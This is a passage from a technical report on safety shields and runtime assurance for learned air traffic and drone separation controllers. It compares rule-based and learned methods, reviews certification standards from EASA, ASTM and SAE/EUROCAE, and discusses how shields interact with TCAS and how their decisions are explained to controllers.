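A bad setting from the network can still switch off the protection in this design, because MVP ignores every future conflict when the look-ahead is zero. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum look-ahead. An engineer can check the arithmetic of each manoeuvre, but not why the network produced the settings behind it. Ribeiro and colleagues could not tell how the network arrived at different combinations of changes for different aircraft.

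### Agent Mallard

A designer can also leave learning out and build the whole controller from rules. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Agent Mallard, which plans for every aircraft in a sector and simulates each plan before it issues any instructions:

1. It gives each aircraft an efficient plan from entry to exit.
2. It simulates the next hour, with variations in wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact.
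3. It takes the earliest conflict, classifies it by the aircraft's climbs or descents, headings and speeds, and looks up a ranked list of remedies. For a head-on conflict at the same level, the first is to move both aircraft into parallel lanes.
4. It simulates the sector again with that remedy. If conflicts remain, it works on the next one, up to three changes deep, and backs up to try another remedy if it gets stuck.
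5. It accepts the first plan without conflicts. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

Mallard depends on airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Neighbouring lanes on the same route can be seven nautical miles apart, and aircraft stay within one mile of their lane, so aircraft in neighbouring lanes are at least five miles apart. The lanes also keep the search small. With five remedies per conflict and three levels of changes, Mallard would have to test at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 modified plans.

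Mallard can change several aircraft's plans, so it could solve the earlier problem of three aircraft in a line, where the middle aircraft's shield had no safe action. Its decisions are also easy to follow, because a controller can see the predicted conflict, its class, the chosen remedy and the condition that triggers each instruction. Mallard's simulation step could also check plans from a learned policy, acting as a shield with a very long look-ahead.

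Passing these simulations does not prove a plan safe, because they cover only some of what might happen and depend on an accurate simulator. Mallard cannot use a manoeuvre outside its library, and Kent and colleagues warn that it may be unable to handle dense groups of aircraft. The evidence so far is limited. British controllers found its reasoning familiar, and it resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios, but the paper gives no figures for separation or delay.

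### A language model that imitates rules

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) instead trained a network to copy rules. Their program used if-then rules to label about 38,000 simulated drone situations "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". They then fine-tuned Qwen-Math-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on written descriptions of the situations and their labels.

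On new situations, the model's agreement with the rules rose from 27 to 88 per cent. A version that learned from rewards for its own sampled answers reached only 53 per cent. The researchers then had the model fly ten drones among others that followed the rules directly, for ten episodes on each of three layouts. NMACs fell from 3.4 to 4.0 per episode with the original model to 1.0 to 1.9 with the best fine-tuned one, but only 52 to 77 per cent of the model's drones finished without an NMAC.

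These results don't yet give a reason to prefer the model to the rules it copied. Running the rules directly would reproduce their decisions exactly and take almost no time, since they are only a few if-then statements. The model would depart from them in about 12 of every 100 decisions if its results held in flight. It also needed about 0.2 seconds per drone, so one computer handling 65 drones in turn would take 13 seconds to make one decision for each. A language model might do better in situations the rules handle badly, but Sharifi, Zongo and Wei leave the comparison with rule-based and reinforcement-learning controllers to future work.

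The model isn't easier to understand either, even though it writes in words. To save time and memory, the researchers limited its answers to ten tokens (short pieces of text), which is enough to name an action but not to explain it.

### Where learned policies beat rules

The mixed-fleet study compares learned and rule-based controllers more directly. It simulates two companies with ten drones each, on routes that merge twice and then cross. The drones can change only their speed. The study's rules improve on the crude ones Chen and colleagues used by also accounting for traffic on merging routes and the drone behind.

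| Company A | Company B | Equipment | NMACs per episode | Mission time, A and B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | A stronger | 0.77 | 5.9 and 7.1 |
| Learned | Learned | A stronger | 0.22 | 7.2 and 8.9 |
| Learned | Rules | A stronger | 0.006 | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Rules | Rules | Equal | 0.53 | 5.1 and 5.1 |
| Learned | Learned | Equal | 0.30 | 7.4 and 7.5 |
| Learned | Rules | Equal | 0.14 | 5.5 and 5.0 |

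Pairs of learned fleets had 71 per cent fewer NMACs than pairs of rule-based fleets when their equipment was unequal, and 43 per cent fewer when it was equal. But their missions took about 25 per cent longer with unequal equipment and nearly 50 per cent longer with equal equipment, so some of the added safety may come from flying more slowly. Sharifi and colleagues describe the learned pairs as more efficient than mixed pairs because the learned pairs earned more reward, although the table shows that the mixed pairs finished sooner.

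The figures for equal equipment are also less reliable. Each NMAC removes two drones, so 0.30 NMACs per episode should leave 19.4 successful drones out of 20, but the paper reports 19.79. The three pairings rank in the same order on both measures.

In both settings, the safest pairing was one learned fleet and one rule-based fleet. This is plausibly because the rules stayed fixed during training, so the learned policy could adapt to predictable traffic. Two learned policies that train at the same time each have to adapt to another that keeps changing. The study did not test this explanation.

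Learned policies therefore outperform hand-written rules when drones on fixed routes can change only their speed, but do worse than MVP in dense traffic where aircraft can also turn. The quality of the rules matters as much as that of the learning. A rule that performs worse than a learned policy may still work well in a shield, because a controller has to find a good action every time, whereas a shield only has to detect a bad one and have a safe replacement.

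### Should the shield be active during training?

Using the shield during training prevents accidents while the policy is still choosing poor actions, which would matter most if some of the training took place on real aircraft. It also lets the policy learn to work with the shield. In Choi and colleagues' test with three small drones, the policy that had never trained with the shield took almost twice as long to finish. But a policy that never encounters the results of its mistakes may come to rely on the shield to correct them.

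Training also has to credit the right action. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate, the shield makes the aircraft brake, and the outcome is good. If the algorithm credits the proposal, training reinforces accelerating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains the critic on the action the aircraft carried out.

Researchers can check whether a policy has come to depend on its shield by training it with the shield and then testing it without one. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) did this with simulated cars in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*. Each car had to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front. The "safety cages" were rules that set a minimum level of braking. At a headway of 1.2 seconds, for example, the car had to brake at no less than 40 per cent of full strength. During training, the car also lost 0.1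 points for every step in which it breached a cage.

The researchers tested each policy with the cages off, in 120 drives lasting up to five minutes. They also trained a deliberately poor version with a smaller network.

| Network | Cages in training | Training collisions | Test collisions | Minimum headway (seconds) | Minimum gap (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 30 | 0 | 1.53 | 15.3 |
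| Standard | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 13.4 |
| Small | No | Not reported | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | Yes | Not reported | 0 | 0.79 | 5.8 |

For the standard network, the cage-trained car's longer minimum headway of 1.69 seconds is weak evidence that the cages helped. Minimum headway reflects only the worst moment in each set of drives, and the cage-trained car came closer when measured in metres. Average headway was the same for both cars, and Kuutti and colleagues do not regard the difference in minimum headway as significant by itself. The evidence from the small network is much stronger, because it collided in every test when trained without the cages and in none when trained with them.

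Neither cage-trained policy failed badly without its cages, so this experiment shows no harmful dependence. The penalty may explain this, because it trained the car to avoid situations in which a cage would act. The researchers also trained a version without the penalty, which learned more slowly, but they did not report how it drove with the cages off. Such penalties can also reduce performance, as the drones that Choi and colleagues penalised for interventions reached fewer waypoints. Following one car along a straight road is also far easier than separating aircraft, because braking is nearly always safe.

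Conrad and colleagues trained their drone policies, which have a memory, to cope with overrides. They gradually increased the share of training flights with an override to one half. Each override lasted half a second to two seconds. During overrides, the critic kept learning from what happened, but the algorithm did not update the policy based on proposals that the drone had not carried out.

The standard network trained with the same overrides, but in 15 per cent of paired test flights it still collided after an override when an identical flight without one did not. The rate fell to between 4 and 6 per cent with three redesigned networks, which also received their own last proposal and a signal that something had overruled it. Wiping the memory after each override made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the traffic. A network with no memory at all also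 did poorly, reaching its destination in only about 10 per cent of flights with three intruders.

The length of each override mattered more than the total length. In 48 per cent of all pairs, the flight with a single two-second override failed while the identical flight without one succeeded. With three overrides of one second each, the share was about 35 per cent. A shield for a policy with a memory should therefore hand back control as soon as it safely can, which conflicts with the earlier advice to hold each command long enough to prevent flickering. These numbers come from one slow drone among ten intruders in a square 20 metres wide, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect for airliners.

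For air traffic, the choice also depends on how often the rules change. A policy trained with a shield adapts to that shield's thresholds. If an authority then changes a separation minimum, engineers can edit the shield in minutes but may have to retrain the policy, which loses one of the main advantages of keeping the shield separate from the policy. They could measure how much the policy depends on the shield's thresholds by testing it with the shield on, off and set to different minima.

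### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Model it needs | Retraining | Readable reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based shield | Each flown action passes the check, if any action can | Traffic prediction and accurate positions | No | Yes |
| Control barrier function or reachability | Safety within the model, usually for one pair | Aircraft motion and limits | No | Partly |
| Observation filter | Nothing for a single flight | Largest expected position error | No | No |
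| Reward penalty | Nothing | Training simulator | Yes | No |
| Constrained learning | Average cost within a limit, if training succeeds | Training simulator | Yes | No |
| Training against false positions | A bound on the average loss of performance | Training simulator and a model of the errors | Yes | No |
| Learned settings for MVP | Nothing in dense traffic | Straight-line prediction and a training simulator | Only the network that chooses the settings | For the manoeuvre, not the settings |
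| Agent Mallard | Each accepted plan passed every simulation | Detailed simulator and fixed lanes | Nothing to train | Yes |
| Language model trained on rules | Nothing | Rules and a simulator to produce examples | Yes | No |
| Shield active in training | The shield's guarantee, but only while it is on | The shield's model and a training simulator | Yes | Only for the shield's changes |

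## Can a shield help a learned controller win approval?

A shield could help because it moves the most important safety requirement out of the network and into ordinary code, which engineers know how to verify. Approval would still be hard because the standards that aviation bodies are writing for machine learning exclude reinforcement learning or cover it only in drafts, and the shield would have to pass a stricter assessment than the policy.

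### Why a network is hard to certify

Aviation authorities approve software largely by checking how engineers developed it. The engineers start with a requirement, such as "block any action predicted to leave two aircraft less than five nautical miles apart", divide it into smaller requirements and write code for each. An auditor can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves and any requirement to the tests that cover it.

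The parameters of a neural network can't be matched to individual requirements. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a small network trained to steer a single simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The network has six inputs, two layers of 128 units and three outputs, for a total of 17,795 parameters. Training set all of them, and no group of them corresponds to the requirement to stay out of the zone.

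A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has worked on this gap since 2019. Its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that people cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details back to what the aircraft needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) adds that such systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in data quality or operating conditions.

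An authority requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Development assurance levels for airborne systems run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. A controller that could steer two airliners into each other belongs at or near level A.

### The runtime-assurance argument

Runtime assurance starts from the assumption that nobody can fully verify the network, so engineers limit what it can do. For a separation controller, the argument has five steps:

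1. A safety assessment identifies what the controller must never cause and how much assurance that requirement needs.
2. Engineers define a boundary far enough from the danger for a recovery to work.
3. They build a monitor and a fallback that are simple enough to trace and test at the required level.
4. They verify the learned policy to a lower level, because the boundary limits the harm its mistakes can do.
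5. In operation, the monitor takes over whenever the policy's action would cross the boundary.

The published standard for this design is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. ASTM wrote it for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, and a learned policy fits that description well. ASTM still requires the protective parts to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets.

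Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from the FAA and Boeing, write in *ASTM F3269* that the standard's earlier title covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition's title refers to aircraft in general, and that edition is still active.

EASA applies similar logic to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In its 2026 conference paper, it suggests that a tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A separation shield verifies only part of a policy's output. It would allow an action that kept aircraft apart but sent one into a thunderstorm, unless the designers had added a rule for storms.

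### What the argument depends on

Suppose a policy proposes an action that would cause a collision once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one such action in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100 million hours. But some causes, such as false position data, can make both fail together. If $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous proposals, $m$ the monitor's ordinary miss rate and $c$ the share of dangerous proposals whose cause also deceives the monitor, the rate that gets through is

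$$\lambda\,[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,].$$

With $c$ at 1 per cent, this comes to about one per million hours, a hundred times worse than before. Making the monitor's logic ten times more reliable would hardly change the result. The policy and shield therefore need more than separate code to be independent. If both read the same satellite receiver, as in Zongo and Wei's drone simulations, one fault can make both fail. Adding a second source of positions, such as radar, would improve safety more than refining the shield's formula.

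The monitor also has to act in time, so the boundary has to allow for how much closer the aircraft get during any delay. The two airliners in the crossing example approach each other at about 11 nautical miles per minute. If the position report, calculation, radio message and pilot's response took 15 seconds altogether (an illustrative figure), the aircraft would be 2.8 nautical miles closer before either began to manoeuvre.

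A monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will alert in time. Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, applied part of EASA's proposed development process to a learned conflict detector. They used recorded flights through a sector of Zurich airspace, shifted in time to create more close encounters. The detector looked for pairs of aircraft that would pass within ten nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. It made two separate predictions and raised an alert only when the two agreed.

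Of these alerts, 99.9 per cent were correct, but the detector missed 16 per cent of the real cases. About 4.5 per cent of the missed cases were conflicts, which amounts to roughly seven missed conflicts per 1,000 cases. That rate might be acceptable in an aid for controllers who are also watching the screen, but it is far too high for a monitor that makes the final decision. Each case is a single moment in an encounter, so a later prediction may catch what an earlier one missed, and a miss matters more when little time is left. Pérez-Castán and colleagues concluded that EASA's process lacked an analysis of how performance changes over time. Their result is also a reason to prefer an explicit distance rule for the monitor.

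The fallback needs as much assurance as the monitor. Handing traffic back to a human controller works only if the learned system has not let more aircraft into the sector than a person can separate. An operator that relied on this fallback would therefore have to cap traffic at what a human controller could take over, which would remove some of the reason for automating.

### Where the rules stand

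EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 they assist people, at Level 2 they act under human oversight, and at Level 3 they operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A shielded agent could fall under any of these levels, depending on whether it suggested instructions, issued them under a controller's supervision or worked alone.

EASA's first formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. EASA says the proposal is meant to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would complete the rulemaking task (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). It will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).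 Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September, EASA had not published its responses.

EASA's guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until June 2026, when the agency released a draft concept paper that also covers Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. Concept papers show applicants what EASA may expect, but they are not binding. EASA cautioned in the previous edition, from 2024, that its objectives were not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

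The draft appears to allow monitors. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes Level 3 oversight by either a remote person who steps in when alerted or an independent "operational oversight system". A shield could be part of such a system, though the essay does not explain what the system would have to check.

According to the same essay, EASA's substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements is to have developers declare the conditions the AI can handle, then show that it operates within them. A distance check tests only predicted separation, so a developer would probably need another monitor to compare the traffic, weather and data quality with the declared limits.

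EASA is also considering credit for systems that make flying safer overall. According to the essay, this credit could lower the required assurance level by one, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A controller responsible for separating airliners would therefore gain little from the credit.

The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard will cover only models trained offline on labelled examples, which excludes a separation controller trained by reinforcement learning. It will also cover models only up to assurance level C, or the equivalent for ground systems. A shield might bring the learned policy within the level limit, if assessors accepted level A for the monitor and level C for the policy, but the policy would still be excluded because of how it was trained.

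The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and a study of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning as due on 30 June 2027. The committee does not intend to change existing standards for whole systems, so engineers would presumably have to use those standards to justify a monitor.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and does not set approval requirements. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. A policy whose parameters are fixed after training belongs to the first category, which is easier to assure.

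Even where objectives exist, applicants have little guidance on how to meet them. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have not yet specified the tools and methods for doing so. In HUCAN, a European research project, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues have written preliminary guidelines for highly automated air traffic systems.

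### A proposal for reinforcement learning

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), by researchers at Delft, makes the most specific proposal. It sorts applications into four levels by how much harm they could do and how much authority they have. The levels have letters similar to those of the development assurance levels, but the two schemes are separate. The table shows the evidence the proposal would require about an agent's actions.

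| Level | Worst consequence | Evidence about actions |
|---|---|---|
| D | Smaller safety margins that a person can cover | No illegal actions in the most common situations |
| C | Less efficient operations, discomfort or a few injuries | The same for sequences of actions in expected use |
| B | Possible fatal injuries | The agent also never enters a "bad" state temporarily to reach a better one |
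| A | Many fatal injuries | Safeguards against undesirable actions, with contingency plans |

Ribeiro and colleagues rank preventing losses of separation in their highest criticality category, so an autonomous separation controller would probably be Level A. A shield with a fallback action closely matches the requirement for that level.

However, an applicant at Level A must also supply everything the lower levels require, so the shield is in addition to the evidence about the policy. Under ASTM's approach, the shield can replace some of that evidence. How much a shield eases approval depends largely on which approach the regulator takes.

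At Levels A and B, the Delft proposal would limit deep reinforcement learning to combinations of situations and actions that the applicant has already tested. This requirement looks impossible to meet literally. An aircraft that observes the horizontal position and velocity of five intruders receives 20 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{20}$ situations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years. Applicants and regulators would have to agree on which situations are similar enough to count as tested.

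Any change to the model at Level A would also require a new certification, so a policy trained with its shield would have to be certified again from the start if it needed retraining for a new separation minimum.

### When the shield and collision avoidance disagree

TCAS measures the distance to nearby aircraft by timing radio replies from their transponders, then estimates how soon they will meet. If the time is too short, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. At cruising altitudes, it does this about 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are then nearly nine nautical miles apart, so the advisory can come before they lose separation.

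International procedures require pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller has told them otherwise. The controller must stop instructing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a controller told one crew to descend while TCAS issued an advisory to climb. That crew descended, and so did the other, which was following its own advisory. All 71 people on board died.

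A shield that issues instructions takes the controller's place, so it should give way to TCAS as a controller does. Once it learns of an advisory, it should stop sending commands to that aircraft and treat the aircraft's future altitude as uncertain when checking other traffic for conflicts. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds gains 750 feet, which is most of the usual 1,000-foot gap to the traffic above. The shield may have to move that traffic before the crew has time to report the advisory by radio.

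A shield can also trigger a TCAS advisory while following its own rules. Suppose it lets an aircraft climb at 3,000 feet per minute and level off 1,000 feet below another. TCAS does not account for the planned level-off. When the climbing aircraft is 1,750 feet below the other, it is 35 seconds from reaching the same altitude, and TCAS may issue an advisory if the two are also converging horizontally. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would still be 40 seconds away when it reached its assigned level. A shield that controls altitude should therefore limit the climb rate near the end of a climb, and tests should count the advisories it causes as well as losses of separation.

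A shield that changes only speed or heading will seldom contradict TCAS directly, since TCAS gives only vertical advice. ACAS X replaces the handwritten logic of TCAS with a table of scores, calculated in advance from a model of how aircraft are likely to move. Some versions can also advise turns, so a shield could order a right turn just as ACAS X advised a left one. Designers would need to decide in advance which system has priority and test both together.

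### What a controller needs to know about an override

A shield's one-line reason for an override, such as "left turn blocked, would pass in front of traffic from the right", is the actual cause, because the code ran that check. It doesn't explain why the policy chose the left turn, which an air traffic controller may need to know if the policy keeps proposing it.

In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) tested three ways of explaining the policy itself on 26 people from industry and science. One showed which aircraft most influenced the agent's decision, and another showed where a change in the situation would lead to a different action. For the third, Hamm built agents with readable rules that show whether the agent is following its route or avoiding traffic.

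Participants' understanding improved by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task, while their trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale. Greater trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, so a better test would be whether explanations help people reject the agent's bad decisions.

Explanations can also look more informative than they are. Mehmeti and colleagues calculated how strongly each input affected their network's score for its preferred action. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates had the most influence, which they interpret as the agent concentrating on safety. The calculation estimates how the score would change if the zone moved, but the zone stayed in the same place throughout their set-up, so the network had no chance to learn the effect of moving it. A controller who saw this result could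 easily conclude that the agent would also avoid a zone somewhere else.

At a 2024 workshop described by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, EASA stressed that explanations should suit the person using them. A human controller with seconds to act needs to know which action the shield blocked, what replaced it and how much time is left, while an investigator needs the full record of positions, proposed actions and checks.

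Some pilots would object however good the explanation was. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and cautions against rules that could give AI operational authority. A controller with a shield would still have that authority, within limits.

### How far use has gone

The AI tools now reaching air traffic control advise people. The FAA's SMART tool went nationwide on 10 November 2026, according to iAfrica. It combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and suggest other routes. Specialists near Washington review its output and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in a first test around Washington, saving each flight an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of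 fuel.

SMART does not separate aircraft, so its record cannot show whether a learned separation controller would be safe. Even though SMART is only advisory, Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Government Accountability Office in October to audit it, citing limited training and little input from frontline staff. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, is testing a similar tool.

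Shielded agents are at a much earlier stage. Choi and colleagues' flight with three small drones involved no controller, pilot or collision avoidance system.

A possible next step is a shadow trial, in which the agent watches live traffic and records what it would have done while controllers separate the aircraft. EASA's draft allows for such evidence, according to mefby. The trial could measure how often the shield would have overruled the policy on real position data, and whether controllers agreed with its reasons. It could not show how traffic would have developed if aircraft had followed the agent's instructions, because once the agent's decision differed from the controller's, the recorded flights would no longer match the ones the agent was trying to control.
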